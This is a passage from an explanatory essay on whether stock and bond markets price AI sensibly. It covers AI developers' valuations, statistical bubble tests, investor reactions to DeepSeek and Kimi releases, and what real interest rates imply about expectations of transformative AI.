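Anthropic's figures are close to OpenAI's. At the third quarter's rate, its revenue is $68 billion a year, though it counts some partner sales more generously than OpenAI does. On the starting assumptions, revenue has to grow 25% a year to justify the offer price of $83 a share, and 28% to justify $111.50, the first price asked for on the open market. The second price is a third higher but requires less than four percentage points more annual growth. Nobody can forecast ten years of growth that precisely, which helps explain why the shares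 could fall below $83 within a week of listing and then rise 34% in about another week.

The long-term growth needed to justify $83 also depends heavily on the next year or two. If Anthropic's revenue tripled in one year, it would need to grow only 13% a year for the following nine. If revenue rose by half in that first year, it would need to grow 22% a year. In the third quarter, revenue was growing fast enough to multiply by 4.7 in a year, but growth had slowed a great deal since the spring.

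PitchBook (2026), a firm that researches private companies, also worked backward from Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion and concluded that it required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue would have to grow roughly 50 to 60% a year from the third quarter's rate, a much harder target than the ten-year calculation gives. The valuation also required a gross margin of 40 to 50%, and PitchBook estimated the actual margin at about 44% in the second quarter. If the margin fell below 35%, PitchBook's estimate of the company's value would fall by 70 to 81%.

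PitchBook's margin figure makes the 30% profit assumption look generous. A company with a 44% gross margin that keeps 30 cents of each dollar of revenue as profit has 14 cents left for research, sales, administration and tax. AI developers would need cheaper computing, or much lower research spending relative to revenue, to reach a 30% profit margin.

### What statistical bubble tests found

Some researchers look for bubbles in the prices themselves, without having to forecast revenue. They reason that a bubble has to grow quickly to survive. Suppose a share costs $100, of which $80 is fundamental value and $20 is bubble. The bubble part pays no dividends, so investors hold it only if they expect it to grow. If they require 8% a year and see a 20% chance each year that it will burst, it has to grow 35% in each year it survives (1.08 divided by 0.8). After five years without a burst, the bubble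 part would be about $90, and the share price would have risen faster and faster.

Sarkar and Wells, two statisticians at Cornell University, tested for this acceleration in the daily share prices of twelve large technology and chip companies. They estimate

today's price = μ + δ × yesterday's price + terms for recent changes + noise,

where μ is a constant. If δ is 1, the price wanders without any tendency to accelerate. If δ is above 1, the price is "explosive", meaning that it tends to rise by more the higher it already is. They repeat the estimate each day with one more day of data, and multiply δ − 1 by the number of days to get a test statistic.

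A bubble begins when the statistic stays above a threshold for at least two months. With 1,000 days of data the threshold is about 0.69, which corresponds to a δ of only 1.0007. If a price moved at random, its statistic would be above the threshold about 10% of the time, so one false alarm among twelve companies would be unsurprising, although the two-month rule should remove some false alarms.

An older version of the test assumes that volatility is constant. The volatility of AI shares changes, so a few weeks of wild trading can look like the start of a bubble. Sarkar and Wells set their thresholds by simulating prices with changing volatility, and they use separate thresholds for the start and end of a bubble. For 2022 to 2026, the older test found bubbles in 11 of the 12 companies, while theirs found them in six: Nvidia, Alphabet, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. These are the clearest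 dates they report, including those of an earlier episode at Tesla.

| Share or index | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq Composite, 1990s | April 1995 | September 2000 |
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 or January 2024 | August or September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | none by spring 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | none by spring 2026 |
| Micron | October 2025 | none by spring 2026 |
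| Nasdaq Composite, 2020–2026 | no bubble found | – |

(The two sets of dates for Nvidia both appear in the paper, one in the text and the other in the charts.)

The evidence for individual companies is weaker than the table suggests. Sarkar and Wells also calculated a range of plausible values of δ for each company from 2022 to 2026, and only Micron's range lay entirely above 1. The test also missed the start of about a third of bubbles in simulations with the most changeable volatility.

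Even when the test correctly identifies a bubble, it is a poor guide to when to sell. It dates the start of the dot-com bubble to April 1995, when the Nasdaq was below 1,000. The index was at 1,114 at the bottom of the crash in 2002, so someone who bought when the bubble "began" and held through the collapse did not lose money. Nvidia's "collapse" in 2024 was only the point when its share price stopped accelerating, and its shares rose from $18 in January 2023 to $147 by November 2024.

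### What an explosive price cannot reveal

A price can also accelerate because investors keep learning good news about the company. In the constant-growth formula, a share that will pay $1 next year is worth $20 if the discount rate is 10% and growth is 5%. If investors raise their growth forecast by one percentage point a year for three years, the price rises 25% to $25, then 33% to $33, then 50% to $50. The test would detect explosive growth even if every forecast was sound. A steady fall in the discount rate would produce the same pattern.

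Sarkar and Wells count it in their favour that Nvidia's bubble dates match its earnings announcements. The match could equally mean that investors were responding sensibly to unexpectedly high profits, which have since grown much further. Micron may be similar, since AI systems need its memory chips, which have been scarce.

A researcher has to compare the price with an estimate of fundamental value to separate the two explanations. Wang and Chen propose tracking the gap between the logarithms of price and estimated value, alongside tests for explosive prices, measures of hype in news and social media, and estimates of how long capital spending takes to pay for itself. A gap that keeps growing while sales disappoint would be better evidence of a bubble than any one of these signs alone. But the gap depends on the analyst's forecasts, so it relies on the assumptions that price tests were meant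 to avoid.

Wang and Chen describe how to carry out such a study but do not report results from one. They instead review other people's evidence and conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with bubbles in some places. They are most suspicious of highly valued private model developers, applications with thin profits and speculative data centres, and least suspicious of the large infrastructure companies that already earn a lot. That ranking is plausible, but it partly reflects which companies are profitable now. The infrastructure companies' profits could fall quickly if the developers they supply ran out of money.

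### What the two sides disagree about

In October 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that the shares of AI companies looked especially expensive. It named possible causes of a sharp fall, including disappointing progress or adoption, stronger competition, shortages of power, and research breakthroughs that reduce the need for data centres. An expert on AI might see the first and last of these coming before other investors, because they are about technology.

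Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that month that valuations were heading towards those of the internet boom. Comparing prices doesn't show whether investors were too hopeful about profits or were accepting too low a return. The IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, also saw a resemblance to the dot-com years but thought a crash would do less damage to banks, because companies were paying for most of the investment without borrowing. That argument is weaker if companies rely more on debt for later spending.

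Officials give such warnings to prepare banks and governments for a fall in prices, even if they don't think one is likely. Technology shares were at record highs a year later, so investors who sold in response missed large gains. The warnings may still have been right about the risk.

Jerome Powell, who then chaired the US Federal Reserve, drew the opposite lesson from the dot-com comparison, pointing out that the leading AI companies have earnings. This is the strongest fact on the optimists' side, but it separates Nvidia more clearly from unprofitable companies like eToys than from Cisco, which made the equipment that carried internet traffic. Cisco was profitable in 2000, but its shares cost about 200 times its annual profit. They fell almost 90% and did not close above their old peak until December 2025. At its March 2026 price, Nvidia cost about 17 times the profit it was making by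 October, so its investors were assuming far less growth. Both companies' profits depended on customers who were building for future demand, and it is uncertain how long Nvidia's customers will keep building.

In November 2025 Michael Burry, the fund manager who bet against Nvidia and Palantir, argued that the large technology companies buying AI chips were overstating their earnings by overestimating how long their equipment would last. Suppose a company buys chips for $60 billion and earns $30 billion a year before subtracting their cost. If it spreads that cost over six years, it reports a profit of $20 billion a year, but if the chips last only three years, the true profit is $10 billion. An auditor can check that the company applied its assumption consistently, but whether a six-year-old chip will still be worth running is largely a technical question. Older chips can still handle smaller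 models and less urgent work, so Burry may be too pessimistic about how long they will remain useful.

Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings call AI a bubble because spending is so far ahead of sales. Optimists point to Anthropic's growth, since revenue that rises more than tenfold in a year can close a large gap quickly. The two sides agree about current revenue but disagree about how long it will keep growing and how much will be left after computing costs. Anthropic's next few gross margin figures will be better evidence on both questions than another test score.

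Investors can also agree on all of this and still disagree about the price because they want different returns, which learning how AI works would not change. If two investors both expect OpenAI to be worth $3.9 trillion in ten years, the one who wants 12% a year will pay $1.25 trillion for the company and the one who accepts 8% will pay $1.8 trillion.

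## Whether markets understand news about AI

Nobody can know for years whether investors are right about OpenAI's revenue in 2036. Their response to a single piece of news is easier to judge, because the content and date of the news are public. If investors understand AI, share prices should move by a sensible amount soon after important technical facts become public.

### How an event study works

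To measure a reaction, researchers first estimate how a share usually moves with the market. They use this to predict its return over a few days around the event, then subtract the prediction from the actual return:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the share's beta and α is its usual gain when the market is flat. On 27 January 2025, alarm about the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek sent Nvidia's shares down 17%. Hansen and Alpert reported in *AI Stock Rout* (2025) that an index of the American market fell 1.45%. If Nvidia's beta was 2, the market accounts for 2.9 percentage points of the fall, and the abnormal return was about −14%. If chance typically moves the share by 3% a day, that is nearly five times a normal move. The true abnormal fall was probably larger, because Nvidia's own fall helped pull the index down.

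The joint hypothesis problem matters less over such short periods. A required return of 15% a year is only about 0.06% a day, so disagreement about the required return barely changes the result.

Investors may have misread the news if the price moves long after the facts came out, moves without new facts, or moves and then predictably reverses. A single price move can reverse by chance, so researchers need many events to show that reversals are predictable. Even when the price reacts late, some investors may have understood the news at once but lacked the money or the nerve to act on it.

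### What was public before Nvidia fell

DeepSeek released the facts that alarmed investors over about a month.

| Date | Event | Nvidia's closing price |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2024 | DeepSeek releases its V3 model and reports a training cost of under $6 million | $137 on 27 December |
| Monday 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1, a reasoning model built on V3; the American market is closed | $138 on 17 January |
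| 22 January | Investors respond to Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres | $147 |
| 24 January | Meta says it will invest up to $65 billion in 2025 | $143 |
| 25–26 January | DeepSeek's app reaches first place in Apple's American app store | – |
| 27 January | Investors sell chipmakers and electricity companies | $118 |
| 28 January | Some buyers return | $129 |

Taboga (2026) reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* that R1 was roughly as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and science, and that DeepSeek charged about a twenty-seventh of the price of o1-preview. Anyone could download the model and test it. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) reports that specialists paid attention immediately, while public interest peaked a week later.

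Nvidia lost about $600 billion of market value in a day, the largest one-day loss any company had ever had, over facts its investors could have read earlier. Bicheno (2025) called the timing of the sell-off "a bit odd" in *AI incumbents wrestle with their DeepSeek hangovers* on 28 January, since the news had been public for a week. DeepSeek's training cost had been public for a month.

The delay could have been rational, because DeepSeek had reported its own costs and investors had reason to wait for outsiders to check them. Suppose the claims, if true, would reduce Nvidia's value by 30%. If investors put the chance that they were true at 10% before the weekend and 65% after it, the price should have fallen 17%. Taboga notes that prices moved only after outside analyses and the first figures on adoption had circulated.

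But it is hard to see what could have changed investors' minds that much in one weekend. The most visible news was the app's ranking, which showed that people liked the product but gave no information about its training cost. The $5.6 million figure also left out earlier research and experiments, and investors could not learn the cost of those from an app store. The timing fits the idea that many investors had not paid attention until DeepSeek became famous, but does not prove it.

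### Was the fall itself a mistake?

Investors feared that developers would need fewer chips if they could train and run good models so cheaply. But cheaper AI might increase use so much that developers would need more chips. On the day of the crash, Kahn (2025) argued in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* that DeepSeek might be less dangerous to Nvidia than many people assumed.

Demand for chips did grow. Nvidia took in $44 billion of revenue in the three months to April 2025, and $82 billion in the three months to April 2026. Taboga estimates that weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many developers' models, rose more than a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Closed models from American laboratories lost market share, but their use still grew nearly fortyfold.

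Nvidia's share price recovered unevenly. It was back to about $140 by 20 February, fell below $100 in April during a wider sell-off over tariffs, and passed its 24 January level in June. Someone who bought at the close on 27 January gained 9% in a day but was losing money ten weeks later. This one episode does not show a predictable reversal.

Investors may have made two opposite errors, overvaluing Nvidia by ignoring DeepSeek for a week and then undervaluing it by exaggerating the damage DeepSeek would do. An engineer who read the V3 paper in December could have seen that training was getting cheaper and bet against Nvidia. That bet would have lost money for most of January, paid off on the 27th and then lost heavily if the engineer had kept it. To do better, the engineer would also have needed to predict how much demand for AI would grow as prices fell, which takes commercial knowledge.

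### Investors reacted differently to Kimi K3

In July 2026 another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, a model that came close to the best American ones. This time investors reacted almost immediately. Taboga compares the two episodes.

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
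| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI | not listed | −35.1% |

The overall market fell by the same amount, but different companies were hit. Running Kimi K3 through a standard set of tests cost 29% to 57% less than running the best American models. That saving was small next to DeepSeek's, so the model was evidence of one more competitor, but not strong evidence that AI needed fewer chips. The biggest losers were Zhipu and MiniMax, Chinese developers that sold similar models and had little other business. Shares in Alibaba hardly moved. It also develops models, but it has shops and a cloud service to sell them through.

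Investors who did not understand the industry would probably not have produced this pattern. But Taboga warns that both periods included company results, and that the second also included a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. He does not claim that the new models caused all of these price changes.

### A crash story without new facts

In late February 2026 a small research firm, Citrini Research, published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In it, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers stop spending, and companies respond to weak sales by buying more AI. Output keeps growing while income from work collapses. Millions of people read it, and American shares fell. IBM and the software company Datadog were among the stocks that fell, while the supermarket chain Kroger and the cleaning products maker Clorox rose.

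The Citrini memo described a possible future and contained no new test results, sales figures or company announcements. If it caused the fall, investors reacted to something they could have thought of themselves. But tariffs were also in the news that day, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone how much of the fall the memo caused.

A new argument can be useful to investors even when the facts are old. Few had worked through what mass office unemployment would do to mortgages or software sales, and a modest increase in their estimate of that risk could justify a modest fall in prices. Each investor could also see that millions of others were reading the memo. In Abreu and Brunnermeier's model of bubbles, that shared knowledge can be enough to make people sell at the same time.

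The economist Basil Halperin, interviewed in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), saw the episode as a sign that investors look many years ahead, but he was not convinced by the story itself. He argued that whatever companies produce becomes somebody's income, so if workers do not receive it, owners do, and someone has to spend it. His interviewer, David Beckworth, said that another economist, Alex Imas, had produced the collapse in formal models only by making extreme assumptions, such as owners saving much more of their income than workers do, which can reduce spending. An investor needed economics to find this weakness, and knowing how language models work would not have helped much.

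### Who gained after ChatGPT appeared?

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, estimated how much of the work done by each American company's staff a language model could do or help with. After OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, shares in companies with the most exposed staff returned about 0.4 percentage points a day more than shares in those with the least exposed. That adds up to about 4 percentage points over ten trading days.

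Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, investors seem to have distinguished between companies by how exposed their staff were to AI. They seem to have expected AI to help exposed companies' shareholders on average, perhaps by cutting costs, though results varied widely within industries. But companies with exposed staff also differ from others in ways that affect their shares, and technology shares can rise together for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

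A few weeks of returns cannot show whether investors were right. A better check would be to follow the same companies' profits for several years and see whether the exposed ones became more profitable than investors had expected in 2022. Later share returns are a weaker test, because much other news has affected them since.

The February 2026 sell-off suggests that investors' opinions about exposure to AI can change. A software company saves money if AI can do its programmers' work, but it loses customers if they can use the same AI to write their own software. Eisfeldt and colleagues measured AI's potential effect on a company's staff but not on its products.

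### Do low interest rates mean that investors underrate AI?

Some economists have asked whether investors take AI too lightly. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should be very high if investors expect AI either to make everyone rich or to kill everyone. People who expect to be rich have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. A standard formula puts the real rate at roughly

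r = ρ + δ + γg

where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, δ is zero and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31%.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish tested the link between real interest rates and growth using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth. Surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results. But none of these countries has ever grown at close to 30% a year, so applying the link to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. In an earlier post, they concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting"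 the arrival of such AI within ten years.

Interest rates are much less informative about smaller probabilities. With the settings above, a bond that pays $100 after inflation in 30 years is worth $41 today if growth stays at 2%. If growth jumps to 30% after 20 years, the bond is worth less than $4, because $100 will mean little to people that rich. Investors who are unsure pay a probability-weighted average of the two.

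| Chance that 30% growth starts in 20 years | Price of the bond today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | $41 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $34 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $22 | 5.1% |
| Certain | $4 | 11.6% |

A real yield of 3% would be very surprising if investors were sure of explosive growth, but much less so if they thought it had a 10% or 20% chance, since other influences can easily move yields by half a percentage point.

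AI shares could be fairly priced even if investors underrate AI. If AI raises both growth and the discount rate by four percentage points, the constant-growth formula gives a share the same value as before. Chow and colleagues consider share prices a poor guide to investors' expectations about AI for this reason, and because a risk of extinction would lower share prices. An AI developer's shares would be underpriced only if its profits were going to grow fast enough to more than offset the higher discount rate.

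### Bond yields fell when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for signs of these expectations in US government bond yields. The latest version of their study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released a major model. If investors thought each release brought explosive growth or extinction closer, yields should have risen. Instead, long-term yields fell by around 0.1 percentage points and stayed lower for weeks.

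To check whether this was luck, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years, and they also allowed for having tested many kinds of bond. A pattern as strong as the real one would occur by chance about 4% of the time over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% of the time over 30 days. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, and did not change significantly around the other 13.

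Something about these dates seems to matter to bond investors, but it is hard to say what. In the simplest model, to explain the bond reaction, the 30 releases together would have had to cut expected growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 2.9 points. Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge that these figures may seem surprisingly large. They also found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or Nvidia's shares, which is odd if the releases contained important news about AI.

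*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) added open-weight models, for a total of 47. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about the same amount around open ones, and the average effect was close to zero. Investors might expect the two kinds of model to benefit different people, but the technology is similar, and with so few releases, other news on the same dates may explain the difference.

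### Why rates might stay low even if AI succeeds

AI could make the economy grow quickly without making most savers richer. Andrews and Farboodi discuss a model by Caleb Maresca in which the gains go mainly to people who own risky assets. Workers who expect to lose income want safe savings, and their demand for bonds pushes yields down. According to Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth in the model rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. Low rates would then be consistent with investors expecting AI to succeed but fearing they won't share in the gains.

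People who think rates are too low may also be unable to correct them. They can sell bonds short, but an investor who bets on extinction cannot collect, and one who bets on abundance will win money when it matters least. The bet pays off earlier only if other investors change their minds. If they went from seeing no chance of explosive growth to seeing a 50% chance, the bond in the table would drop from $41 to $22, and a short seller would gain almost half its price. Until then, the short seller has to pay the bond's return. The American government bond market is worth $32 trillion, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026), so even a $30 billion bet would be about 0.1% of it.

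### Real rates in late 2026

Real rates have risen a good deal. The 10-year real yield on US government bonds was 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*). The 30-year real yield was 2.75% at the end of March, which Halperin called the highest in 20 or 25 years, and about 2.95% on 24 September (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*).

AI probably explains only part of the recent rise in long-term yields. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the rise to AI, mostly through investors' expectations of faster growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They considered inflation and government deficits more important. AI companies' borrowing also pushes yields up, whatever investors think the technology will achieve.

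Bond yields moved with AI shares in the autumn. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) reports that yields dropped sharply on 15 October on worries about AI, even though two inflation reports had come in higher than expected. The drop is consistent with investors losing confidence that AI would raise growth, but frightened investors usually buy government bonds when shares fall, whatever the cause, which also lowers yields. Yields climbed again in November because investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates.

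The nominal yield on 30-year bonds rose by about one percentage point between late February and early October, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If AI caused a fifth of that rise, it added about 0.2 points. In the simple model above, the yield would rise that much if investors went from ruling out explosive growth in 20 years to giving it a 6% chance, or if they became certain that the economy would grow 2.2% a year instead of 2%.

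Halperin concludes that investors do not expect 30% growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expect 5%. Growth of 5% would still be extraordinary for the United States, and AI developers could earn enormous profits from it. Bond investors could therefore be right to dismiss the most extreme forecasts while shareholders underestimate what AI companies will earn.
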